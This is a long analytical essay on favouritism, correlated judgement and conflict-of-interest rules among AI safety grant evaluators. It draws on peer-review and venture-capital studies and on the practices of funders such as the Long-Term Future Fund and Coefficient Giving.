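The formula also assumes that the evaluator reports her estimate honestly, but she often has to persuade someone else to approve the grant. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, modelled a reviewer who advises a committee. The reviewer has better information about applications in his own area, but also gets a private benefit when the committee funds one. He therefore recommends an application in his area even if its expected quality falls short of the committee's bar, as long as the shortfall is smaller than that benefit.

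The committee in the model knows about the tie. While the reviewer's private benefit is small, the committee follows his advice, because slightly biased advice from an expert is better than none. Once the benefit passes a certain size, his recommendation carries no information, and the committee rejects every application from his friends. Strong favouritism can therefore hurt deserving friends too, but only if the committee knows how biased the reviewer is. An approver at an AI safety funder who hasn't heard about a friendship would keep trusting the advice.

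### Why better information can still be unfair

Favour distorts the ranking of applicants mainly because an evaluator knows some of them and not others. If she favoured them all equally, adding five points to every score would leave the order unchanged. The table shows the chance that she funds each kind of applicant if she funds those she estimates at 60 or above. It uses the same noise as before, 6 for people she knows and 10 for strangers, and assumes that her random errors follow a bell curve.

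| True value of the project | Stranger | Acquaintance, no favour | Acquaintance, favour of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (below the bar) | 16% | 5% | 20% |
| 65 (above the bar) | 69% | 80% | 95% |

Information alone helps acquaintances with strong projects and hurts those with weak ones, because the evaluator can tell them apart more easily, whereas favour helps both groups. With a favour of 5, she still judges acquaintances more accurately than strangers, but a stranger with a project worth 65 has a 69% chance of a grant, while an acquaintance with an equally good project has a 95% chance. Without any favour, the gap would still be about 11 percentage points.

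The gap grows if the evaluator knows that very high estimates are often partly luck, and so adjusts each one towards the average project, adjusting more when she is less certain. Suppose projects are worth 40 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A stranger now needs a raw estimate of 80 to clear the bar, and an acquaintance only about 67. If the project is worth 65, the stranger's chance falls to 7%, compared with 36% for the acquaintance. The stranger loses out because the evaluator knows less about him, even though she has shown no favour and made no mistake. A funder that wanted to help him would have to spend time or money finding out more, for instance through a longer interview or a small trial grant.

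### Reviewers who work in the applicant's area

Li tested her model on almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Committees of active scientists score these applications, and the NIH funds them almost strictly in order of score. Li counted a reviewer and applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

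Scientists whom many reviewers cite are probably better than average, so Li couldn't simply compare applicants whom reviewers had cited with those they hadn't. But each committee has permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent ones. For example, one applicant might have been cited by two permanent members, and another by one permanent and one temporary member. In the appendix to the published version of *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li checks that applicants matched in this way were of similar quality.

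Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists often apply for the large grants she studied with research that is nearly finished, and they publish it even if they don't get the money. So she matched application titles to the applicants' later papers, leaving out papers that appeared late enough for the grant to have affected them.

Li found that NIH reviewers favoured applicants who worked in their own area, but were also better at recognising good work there. Each additional permanent member who worked in an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, as much as if the application's quality had improved by a quarter of a standard deviation. The correlation Li used to measure how well reviewers recognised good work was over 50% higher for applicants with at least one related permanent member. If the NIH had treated related applicants as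 if they were unrelated, the research it funded would have earned 2 to 3% fewer citations and publications.

In the published version of *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) wrote that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. Committees differed a great deal in how well they chose, but removing the effect of evaluators' ties to the people they judged seemed to worsen the choices of good and bad committees alike.

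Some of the harm from favouritism wouldn't appear in these figures. Jessica Love's *When the Experts Are Biased* reports Li's point that researchers who expect bias against their field or institution may put less effort into their research and applications. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) quotes Li's comparison with an "old boys club". A student from a minority group or a rural college might decide not to enter a field that seems clubby. Li's method compares people who applied, so it can't count those who were put off earlier.

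Her result applies best to AI safety evaluators who work on the same kind of research as the applicant, like the part-time managers of the Long-Term Future Fund. It supports Karnofsky's argument about housemates less strongly, since a reviewer can cite someone for years without meeting them. Citations are also a poorer measure of quality in AI safety, because much of a paper's audience may belong to the same small community as the evaluators, and a high citation count could partly reflect their shared taste.

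Other NIH research does suggest that expert panels can learn something from a proposal that the applicant's record doesn't show. In a study of more than 130,000 funded NIH grants, Li and a colleague found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. This held after they accounted for the scientist's past publications, grants and institution. But these panels had 25 to 50 members and detailed applications with preliminary results, while an AI safety evaluator may have a short proposal from a recent graduate.

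### Mentors, colleagues and co-authors

Evaluators seem to judge less well when they have closer ties to the applicant. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) studied 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. The researchers won a court ruling to get the scores after the council refused to release them. Five reviewers rated each applicant's scientific competence from 0 to 4, along with the proposal's relevance and methods. Wennerås and Wold measured how far applicants' publications explained their competence scores, and what else affected those scores.

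An applicant with a tie to a committee member scored 0.22 points higher for competence than an equally productive applicant of the same sex without one. The applicant without a tie would have needed 67 more impact points to make up the difference. Impact points count papers weighted by how often other researchers cite the journal, and three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* would have added slightly more than 67. The average applicant had 40. The council barred the tied reviewer from scoring the applicant, so the higher score came from the other committee members.

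Wennerås and Wold called this nepotism, but their evidence for that is not clear-cut. Only about 14 applicants (12 to 13%) had a tie, and the bonus could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 105 impact points. The study also didn't measure later outcomes, so it can't rule out that applicants from a reviewer's laboratory were better in ways their publications didn't yet show. In that case, part of the bonus would have been deserved.

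Sandström and Hällsten repeated the analysis on the council's applications from 2004 and adjusted better for differences between committees and research fields. The earlier disadvantage for women had reversed, but applicants with ties to a reviewer still scored about 15% higher. Two officials of the Swedish Research Council, which had absorbed the old medical council, replied in Läkartidningen (2009), the journal of the Swedish Medical Association. They pointed out that individual reviewers set their scores long before the meeting, without knowing which colleagues had declared a conflict. They also suggested that people who work with leading scientists may simply write better proposals. In the council's own analysis, declared ties were associated with high scores in 2007 but not in 2006.

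The officials' point about timing is a good argument against the idea that reviewers gave extra points after seeing a colleague leave the room. It doesn't rule out favour, because reviewers in a small research community may know who works with whom even if nobody declares a conflict. The Swedish studies make it likely that connected applicants had a persistent advantage, but they can't show how much of it came from favour.

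Spain provides a much better test because its centralised exams for academic promotion used committees of randomly assigned evaluators. Among candidates with similar networks, it was random whether someone faced a former adviser or a panel of strangers. This removes the usual problem that well-connected candidates may be better researchers to begin with.

Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015), in *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions*, found that having an acquaintance on the committee made promotion significantly more likely. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that having a co-author or doctoral adviser on the committee helped as much as one extra standard deviation of research output. A weaker tie, such as an evaluator having once sat on the candidate's thesis committee, had about a quarter of that effect.

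Zinovyeva and Bagues found that candidates who won promotion with the help of a weak tie to an evaluator went on to publish more than other promoted candidates, as one would expect if the evaluator had useful information about them. Promoted candidates with a strong tie, such as an adviser, colleague or co-author, had worse research records than others both before and after promotion. In these cases, favouritism outweighed any extra information the evaluator had.

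Bramoullé and a co-author later used the same Spanish data to separate favour from information by how each affects decisions, without using data on what candidates did afterwards. Favour lowers the bar for connected candidates. Information makes decisions about them look more random to someone who sees only their publications, because the evaluator is also reacting to things the publications don't show. The researchers found both effects, which agrees with the evidence on candidates' research five years after promotion.

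The Spanish results are the most useful for AI safety because the ties are personal and evaluators were assigned at random, which makes the comparison fair. They suggest that an evaluator who once heard an applicant speak, or sat on a panel that judged her, probably adds more information than bias, but that the applicant's former supervisor probably doesn't. However, a Spanish promotion was for an academic career, so an adviser had more reason to help than with a one-year grant. An adviser may also have valued a candidate's teaching, which publications don't measure. Nobody assigns AI safety evaluators at random, and they often choose whom to consider, so favour has more chances to affect the result.

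People may also trust private impressions too much even when no friendship is involved. Li, Hoffman and Kahn studied 15 firms that introduced tests for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Among managers with similar applicants, those who more often overrode the test's recommendations ended up with worse employees on average. AI safety evaluators have no test of research ability with a comparable record to defer to, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a gut feeling about a person contains something valuable merely because it is hard to put into words.

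### Ties that affect the result after the money is paid

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, in which investors back young companies, lose money on most of them and depend on a few large successes. One study of that industry supports him. *Alumni Networks in Venture Capital Financing* (Garfinkel, Mayer and colleagues, 2021) found that a third of deals involve a founder and an investor from the same university. Investors were more likely to fund founders from their own university and made larger investments in them. These companies were also more likely to go public later, which suggests that investors were not wasting money on friends with weak companies.

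But the better results don't necessarily come from better choices. A company may succeed because it got more money, or because an investor worked harder for a founder he liked. The same could happen in AI safety, where evaluators help shape proposals. If they give more help to people they know, those grantees will have more to show at renewal, and the evaluator's original choice will look better than it was.

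Ties among the investors themselves seem to hurt their results. Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2016), in *The cost of friendship*, found that venture capitalists with the same ethnic, educational or career background were more likely to invest together, but less likely to succeed when they did. The effect was largest for early-stage companies. After several tests, they concluded that the most likely cause was poor decisions after the investment, so these investors may have picked companies as well as anyone else. Du and Hellmann (2019), in *Getting Tired of Your Friends*, found that investors with deeper relationships got weaker results, particularly in "hot" markets, when money is plentiful.

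Some familiarity may still help. Taglialatela and Barontini cite research in which the chance of a successful sale or stock market listing first rises and then falls as investors do more deals together. They also cite evidence that the pattern depends on what counts as success, since investors with a longer shared history were more likely to sell a company to another firm than to list it.

These studies are more relevant to relationships between funders than to friendships between an evaluator and an applicant. AI safety funders often support the same organisations, and their evaluators know one another, so two funders who like each other might each assume the other is watching a struggling grantee. The damage is probably smaller than in venture capital, because investors often help run a company, while Coefficient's evaluators commonly check in every six months. Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's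 board, however, was much closer to the venture capital arrangement.

### Can past AI safety grants settle the question?

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed two rounds of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, at least two years after the money was paid out. He searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and judged whether the project had done as well as expected. Not all of the grants were for AI safety research, and one paid for a community centre in Moscow.

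| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected. If the six projects with unknown outcomes had also succeeded, the share would be 74%. Sempere spoke of a success rate of 30 to 40%, which is closer to the successful projects' share of the money than to their share of the grants. He found the rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

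The review can't show whether managers had better information about applicants they knew or simply favoured them. Sempere didn't record which grantees the managers had known beforehand, and he didn't follow up rejected applicants. He noticed that people with experience in the work they proposed did significantly better, but a stranger could have seen that experience on a CV. The managers' published reasoning is also of limited help. For one of the two rounds, the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) announcement explains that the managers reached consensus through a mixture of independent voting and discussion. Without the individual votes, nobody can check whether the manager who knew an applicant was the most optimistic about them.

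Comparing projects' results with the evaluator's expectations could reveal favouritism if the funder had kept better records. If an evaluator expects too much of her friends, their projects should disappoint her more often. To check this, a funder would need the scores she gave at the time and a list of the people she knew. It would also have to allow for her estimates of strangers being noisier. When estimates are noisy, the applicants who get funded are disproportionately those she happened to overrate, so strangers' projects disappoint her for this reason too. Friends and strangers could therefore disappoint her equally often even if she favoured her friends.

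Success is also hard to define in this field. Sempere rated a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected. Average views per video had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000. But he pointed out that it matters more whether the videos produce researchers or donors, or change society in some broader way, and that remained uncertain. For the Moscow centre, he relied largely on the organiser's own account.

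Although Sempere didn't work for the fund, he left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of his own perceived conflicts of interest. These were 18% of the 28 grants in the two rounds. He also kept most of his individual assessments private, because a speculative and possibly mistaken verdict could hurt a grantee who had taken a reasonable risk. As a result, other people can't add information about ties and repeat the analysis.

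Even perfect records would need to cover far more than 23 grants. Suppose favouritism halves the success rate, so that 10% of grants to strangers become hits but only 5% of grants to friends do. By the usual statistical standards, a funder would need about 430 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the Long-Term Future Fund's 2022–23 pace of 263 grants a year, that would have taken more than three years, followed by a long wait for results. The hits-based defence of ties is therefore difficult to refute from experience, because a funder that expects over 90% of its projects to fail will learn little from a few failures among friends.

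Bramoullé's method could give a faster answer, since it needs only the applications, the decisions and a record of who knew whom. A funder of the Long-Term Future Fund's size could try it on its own files. But if evaluators favour some friends much more than others, their decisions will look random from the outside, just as they would if the evaluators had better information. Applicants in AI safety also have thinner written records than those in Spanish academia, which leaves less to compare the decisions with. The method would still at least show whether evaluators hold people they know to a lower standard.

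## Do shared beliefs narrow the research that gets funded?

Shared beliefs can lead careful evaluators to make the same mistake. Suppose twelve evaluators, none with a conflict of interest, all got the idea from the same few people that a certain approach to AI safety is hopeless. Each carefully reads a proposal to pursue that approach and rejects it. Because the evaluators' views came from the same source, the twelve rejections may amount to only one independent opinion.

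### How many independent judgements does a panel contain?

Suppose each evaluator's estimate equals the project's true value plus a random error, and all the errors have the same variance, *s*². Let *r* be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. It is 0 if one evaluator's mistakes are no guide to another's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The average of *n* estimates then has this error variance:

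*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates has an error variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent evaluators who would be as accurate as the panel:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise concluded that any set of sources whose errors overlap is worth as much as a smaller number of independent sources.

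| Evaluators | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

A panel of any size is worth at most 1/*r* independent evaluators, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges. The limit is 10 evaluators when *r* is 0.1 and 2 when it is 0.5. It exists because adding experts reduces the error specific to each of them but not the error they share, as *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) explains.

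A funder with twelve like-minded evaluators gains almost nothing by adding a thirteenth from the same circle. If the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.5, the panel goes from being equivalent to 1.85 independent evaluators to 1.86. An equally accurate evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the others' could raise that to 2.85, but only if the funder gave that person's score about 35% of the total weight. With a simple average of all thirteen scores, the figure would be about 2.1.

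No AI safety funder appears to have published an estimate of *r*. Some of their practices probably raise it, such as letting managers read the lead investigator's assessment before giving their own scores, or asking the same few experts about every applicant.

### Experts can be harsher on their own subject

The best experiment on evaluators' closeness to a subject comes from medical research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a competition that the researchers helped a US medical school run for research ideas on endocrine disease, which affects the body's hormones. The competition drew 150 short proposals. The researchers recruited 142 accomplished scientists from the school, some of whom had never published on the disease, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. The evaluators didn't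 know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them, so friendship could hardly have affected the results.

In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The gap between the closest and most distant evaluators was about one point, compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 for all scores. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more flaws. Rivalry would probably have caused a sudden drop for the closest proposals, but scores fell steadily.

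Li found the reverse at the NIH, where reviewers favoured work in their own area. Those reviewers, however, knew the applicants' names and discussed the applications in committee. Perhaps expertise makes reviewers more critical of a proposal, while knowing who wrote it or wanting money for their field makes them more lenient. An AI safety fund with specialists in one area and generalists in the others could therefore favour the specialists' area, or underfund it because reviewers spot the problems only in that area's proposals.

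Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Proposals with a little novelty scored better, but the most novel fifth scored markedly worse. This evidence is weaker, because researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty without changing it in other ways. The most novel ideas may also have deserved their low scores.

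The result should still trouble a funder looking for hits. Scores for novel proposals were no more spread out than the rest, although one might expect a few evaluators to have seen a possible breakthrough where others did not. If the low marks were a mistake, the evaluators mostly shared it, so averaging in more scores would not have removed it. Hiding the applicants' names did not prevent the low marks.

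### Reviewers from the same school of thought

Scientists may also favour work by people they have never met, if it rests on assumptions they share. In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience papers submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. The journal asks reviewers only whether the science is valid and can publish every paper that passes, so reviewers have little reason to favour a friend's paper over a rival's.

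Reviewers nevertheless scored papers about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the authors in the network of co-authors. A reviewer who had written a paper with one of the authors had a 7% chance of recommending rejection, compared with 20% for reviewers at least three steps away.

Reviewers who had only a co-author in common with a paper's authors were still kinder to it than more distant reviewers. Teplitskiy and colleagues argue that such reviewers have little to gain from favouritism, and more likely belong to the same "school of thought" as the authors, with similar views about which methods to trust. They conclude that recusing close colleagues would not remove the bias, and that journals and funders also need reviewers from different professional networks.

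Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on a difference of only about 0.09 points, or a tenth of a standard deviation. Actual co-authors were more generous by a further 0.14 points, some of which could be personal favour. Authors could also suggest reviewers, and they had suggested over half of the co-authors who reviewed their papers. The study also can't show which reviewers were right, because closely connected reviewers may have been too kind or distant ones too harsh.

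Evaluators sometimes notice when a proposal's referees all come from one close-knit group. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a study of physics grant committees in which one member asked for extra reports on a proposal because the original referees all "belonged to a mutual admiration society". An AI safety funder could also ask for extra reports, but only if one of its evaluators knows the field well enough to recognise such a group and does not belong to it.

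In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still doing research. After a scientist's death, collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published markedly more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

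Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the field's leader. This matters for AI safety because a researcher who expects evaluators to dismiss her approach may never apply, so even an open-minded evaluator would not see her proposal. But the study covers whole fields rather than funders, and it doesn't show that anyone had turned the newcomers down for grants.

### What AI safety evaluators have in common

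Karnofsky acknowledged in a 2016 essay that hits-based giving risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued that this had happened. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI regulation and stopped operating that year for lack of money. The funders he criticised had declined to support it, so he knew first-hand how they reject applicants but also had a reason to find fault with them.

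Green-Lowe looked up the careers of evaluators at the five funders he considered the largest: the Long-Term Future Fund, Macroscopic, Longview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Open Philanthropy. He relied on LinkedIn profiles and official biographies. He counted some people as part advocate and part researcher:

| Main background | People | Counted as advocates | Counted as researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
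| Political advocacy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Possibly political advocacy | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A little political experience | 10 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Research | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 19 |

This gives 3.8 researchers for every advocate. The ratio depends on his rules, and would fall to 2.2 if all five borderline people counted fully as advocates. He also classed some recent graduates as researchers, included posts that Longview had not yet filled, and could not cover the anonymous evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Still, researchers would be a minority only under very different rules.

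Green-Lowe also found that the evaluators had almost no grantmaking experience from outside effective altruism. A few had worked at ordinary charities, but none of those working on AI seemed to have given out grants at a traditional foundation. Longview did employ someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, and Green-Lowe suggested that its AI team ask him for help.

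Green-Lowe thought these backgrounds explained why US AI governance had, by his estimate, three researchers for every advocate. He reasoned that evaluators who came from research would understand research proposals better and feel more comfortable funding them. The causation could equally be reversed, since a funder that believes in research will hire researchers. In that case, hiring a few lobbyists would change little unless senior staff and donors also changed their minds. If Boudreau's result applies here, researchers might be unusually hard on research proposals.

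Hiring can also select for a way of thinking. In the rejection letter posted under Muehlhauser's recruiting post, Coefficient said that successful candidates were comfortable "thinking in terms of expected value and tradeoffs" and wrote in the analytical style its evaluators use. It also praised project ideas that were plausibly important, neglected and tractable, which are effective altruism's three standard tests for choosing a cause. These skills are useful for the job, but the members of a panel chosen for them are likely to overlook the same things.

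### How the funders replied

Green-Lowe sent drafts to all five funders. Several corrected factual errors, but he felt none had answered his main criticism. One evaluator told him that public complaints like his could make it harder to recruit people with political experience. By then Open Philanthropy had hired a governance expert and Longview was advertising for an AI policy specialist.

The funders had given different reasons for declining to fund his organisation. Open Philanthropy praised its policy ideas but doubted its political skills, and said it set an especially high bar for lobbying groups because US tax rules make donations to them scarce. Longview thought the organisation did good work but saw better opportunities. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that it was conflating everyday AI failures with the danger of human extinction. He also said the fund had no common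 criteria because it deliberately used managers with different principles.

A commenter on Green-Lowe's fundraising appeal made a good argument for trusting the funders. He listed eight funders and donors who had reportedly passed on the organisation, and pointed out that funders often know damaging things they can't publish. The strength of this argument depends on how independently the eight made their decisions. One of the organisation's founders, well known in AI safety, had left within a year, and Green-Lowe suspected that funders gave his departure far too much weight. An evaluator at the Survival and Flourishing Fund reported "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". If most of the eight were reacting to the same departure or asking the same people in Washington, their rejections are much weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be.

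### Complaints from other directions

Other advocates share Green-Lowe's view of where the money goes. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* counts 158 grants from 2025 in Coefficient's main AI fund and classes only three as policy work. None of the three recipients could do much lobbying. The count doesn't account for grant size, and the fund's list has since grown to 189. Coefficient also gave $3 million in 2024 to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which can lobby.

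Some researchers complain that funders neglect theory. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* argues that Open Philanthropy spends too much on testing models and studying their inner workings, and on academics whose methods would fail for an AI far more capable than people. Its author wanted more "conceptual" work on how to align such a system at all, and evaluators who could judge that work on its technical merits instead of the applicant's credentials. He criticized Schmidt Sciences on similar grounds, but thought the Survival and Flourishing Fund was doing a great job. He had helped several projects raise money, and some of his friends had grants from the funders he reviewed.

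A researcher who commented on Muehlhauser's post wanted support for human intelligence amplification, which aims to make people smarter so they can cope better with AI. He had asked Coefficient staff whether it was worth applying to become an evaluator in that area but got no answer.

These critics want different things, and a funder would need a much larger budget to satisfy them all. Every funder that rejects most proposals will have critics on all sides, so the complaints alone are weak evidence of insularity. They would be stronger evidence if the neglected approaches had later succeeded with other funding. Such success is hard to observe in AI safety, so a mistake that funders share can last a long time. Green-Lowe pointed out that a malaria funder can see whether fewer people get malaria, but an AI safety funder may not learn whether its grants prevented a catastrophe until it is too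 late.

Donors can also narrow the range of work that gets funded. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser said his team recommended such projects to other donors, and that the shortage was of good projects, not money. Good Ventures has since become open to more of this work, case by case. An evaluator's beliefs would not explain a gap like this, but an evaluator who spends years looking for projects the donor will accept could come to share the donor's beliefs.

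### When agreement is a good sign

Evaluators may agree because they are right. If twelve engineers all reject a bridge design, it is probably unsafe, even if they attended the same university. The formula concerns correlated errors, and evaluators who are all correct have made no errors. A funder that believes an approach is useless should not fund it just to diversify its grants.

As a rough illustration of why evaluators' independence matters, suppose an unusual approach initially has an even chance of working, and each evaluator judges it correctly 70% of the time. If two independent evaluators reject it, there is still about a 16% chance that it would work. If twelve do, the chance falls to about 1 in 26,000. Now suppose it would do eight times as much good as the funder's usual projects if it worked, and none otherwise. The funder should back it if its chance of working exceeds 12.5%,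 which it does after two independent rejections but not after twelve. When twelve evaluators think alike, their rejections may be much closer to two independent rejections in evidential value than the funder realises.

AI safety funders also differ in outlook. When the critic who faulted several funders' taste attacked Manifund's choice of evaluators, Manifund replied that it was less pessimistic about AI than he was and that it had also helped PauseAI, which wants to halt AI development. Muehlhauser has said that Open Philanthropy funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental questions, including whether AI poses catastrophic risks at all. Its grantees sometimes lobbied for nearly opposite policies. He hoped for several more funders as large as Good Ventures, with different strategies.

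An evaluator who funds people she disagrees with partly corrects for her own priors, but she still chooses which disagreements are interesting. For example, she might pay both a sceptic and a believer to write about AI risk, but never consider paying anyone to organise a protest.

### Measuring idea diversity

A funder could start by measuring the spread of topics it funds. It would sort its grants into research approaches, calculate each approach's share of the money, and divide 1 by the sum of the squared shares. Five equally funded approaches would give a score of 5. If one approach received 80% of the money and four others received 5% each, the score would be about 1.5. The result depends on the categories, since a broad label such as "model testing" could cover either varied projects or twenty versions of the same one. Asking grantees about their assumptions, such as how soon they expect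 powerful AI and whether current training methods could make it safe, would reveal some of what topic labels miss.

By the same calculation, the thirteen funders in Manifund's 2026 list are as concentrated as three funders of equal size, because Coefficient accounts for over half of the expected giving. So even if each funder had a distinct outlook, most of the money would still reflect the views of very few of them.

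Another possible measure is the overlap between funders' grantees. If one funder supports 100 organisations, another supports 50, and both support 30 of the same ones, they share 30 out of 120, or 25%. No such figure appears to exist for the main AI safety funders, but comments under Muehlhauser's post suggest that the overlap is considerable. He said that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees had already received money from Coefficient, though he did not recognise many of the others. Scott Alexander had named five organisations that could use more money, and another commenter replied that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, mostly within the past year. Overlap can also occur because good organisations sensibly avoid depending on one donor, and two funders with no shared grantees might still fund the same idea.

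Funders that record separate scores could estimate how much their evaluators err together. If the errors they share are unrelated to quality, the correlation between two evaluators' scores is a rough upper limit on *r*, because real differences in quality also push their scores in the same direction. At *PLOS ONE* the correlation was only about 0.19, so twelve such reviewers would be equivalent to at least 3.9 independent ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may be best placed to try this, because its S-process software already shows evaluators where they disagree most. The fund would need to use the values evaluators entered before discussing the applications.

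None of these measures shows whether selection narrows the range of ideas, because evaluators can only choose from the ideas they see. To find out, a funder could compare the spread of topics among all its applications with the spread among its grants. The 2026 grantmaking.ai round would allow a first attempt, but with only 33 grants, chance could distort the result. The comparison would also miss anyone who didn't apply because they expected a rejection.

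## What do funders' conflict rules require, and do disclosure and recusal work?

Funders wrote conflict-of-interest rules for cases where an evaluator may want a particular person to get the money. These rules can't do much about beliefs that a whole group of evaluators shares. The rules usually rely on disclosure and recusal. People who make AI safety grants disagree about how much of each they need, mainly because the evaluator with the conflict often knows the most about the application.

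### Coefficient Giving's policy

Evaluators at Coefficient Giving must update a list of their relationships and financial interests at least once a year. The legal team reads the list, consults senior staff and sometimes the evaluator, and recommends how to handle each conflict. The mildest remedy is to tell the grant's other approvers. The lawyers can also ask for an independent review of the proposal or take the evaluator off the investigation. When an investigation or renewal begins, the evaluator must make sure her manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and any steps it requires.

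The choice of remedy depends on how intense the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether a reasonable alternative reviewer is available. Considering who else could review is sensible, but it makes the policy weakest where the field is smallest. Suppose an evaluator's close friend applies for a grant. If six of her colleagues know the subject, the lawyers can give the application to one of them. If she is the only specialist in her area, they may just tell her approver about the friendship, and she keeps control of the grant even though fewer people could notice if she gets it wrong.

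Disclosing a conflict to the approvers is a weaker safeguard under Coefficient's shortened approval process, because a single colleague may have to decide how far to discount the investigator's enthusiasm. Coefficient's public summary doesn't describe a separate procedure for conflicts involving its most senior staff, although in 2017 the person with the closest ties to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's executive director.

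The policy also requires staff to disclose any gift worth over $50 that they can't politely refuse, and to get approval before accepting outside pay. They may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, or trade on confidential information. The investment rules, which also cover bets on prediction markets, apply to Coefficient's staff, so they don't affect the Anthropic shares that its main donors moved into a foundation.

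Coefficient now discourages staff from joining nonprofit boards, especially those of grantees, because a director owes loyalty to the nonprofit and may have to keep its secrets from Coefficient. It suggests they attend board meetings as observers or just give detailed feedback instead. The 2025 version of the policy, from when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy, had no section on boards.

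People disagree about whether a board seat is a problem. *COI policies for grantmakers* (Wise, 2023) lists board membership among the ties a policy should consider. One commenter replied that funders elsewhere often take board seats to get some control over how a grantee uses their money. Another pointed out that a seat held on the funder's behalf is different from a charity applying to a fund where one of its directors works. Karnofsky held his seat on OpenAI's board on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

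The system depends on evaluators reporting their own ties. Coefficient tries to encourage this by promising never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone and by treating a failure to disclose as a possible performance issue. It doesn't seem to have published how often its lawyers choose each remedy. The policy would be much weaker if 95% of conflicts ended with an email to one approver than if half ended in recusal, but outsiders can't tell from its text how often each happens.

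### Why Open Philanthropy stopped publishing relationships

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy disclosed relationships between its staff and grantees in its public descriptions of grants. It then stopped doing this by default and removed most of the old disclosures from its website. It kept a few that people had already discussed elsewhere, or that were important for understanding the basic case for a grant. Open Philanthropy said that its views on what was important to share had changed, and that some disclosures seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees. Evaluators still had to disclose these relationships to the people who approved their grants.

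The decision was part of a wider move to publish less. Karnofsky (2016) had announced in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that Open Philanthropy would no longer write in detail about every grant. Two blog posts about the risks of AI had taken him more than 70 hours and still only outlined his reasoning broadly. In political work, publishing a grantee's plans could help the grantee's opponents. He also said that the general public offered few useful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied mostly on the communities that knew its subjects best.

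These are decent reasons for not explaining a grant at length, but they have little to do with disclosing ties. A funder can say in one sentence that an evaluator used to work for the grantee. If most of a funder's criticism comes from people inside the field, those critics may already know who is friends with whom, so public disclosure is mainly useful to people outside it.

A commenter called Larks made a similar argument in 2020, after Habryka (2020), a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, asked for comments on its draft conflict rules in *Request for Feedback*. Larks wrote that complexity and hostile opponents were not good reasons for hiding conflicts, and that the policy made him assume a significant chance that any given decision was unfairly biased. He accepted that Open Philanthropy mostly advised a few rich people who could ask for private details. But the Long-Term Future Fund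 took donations from the public, so he compared it to a listed company, which has to disclose far more than a private one.

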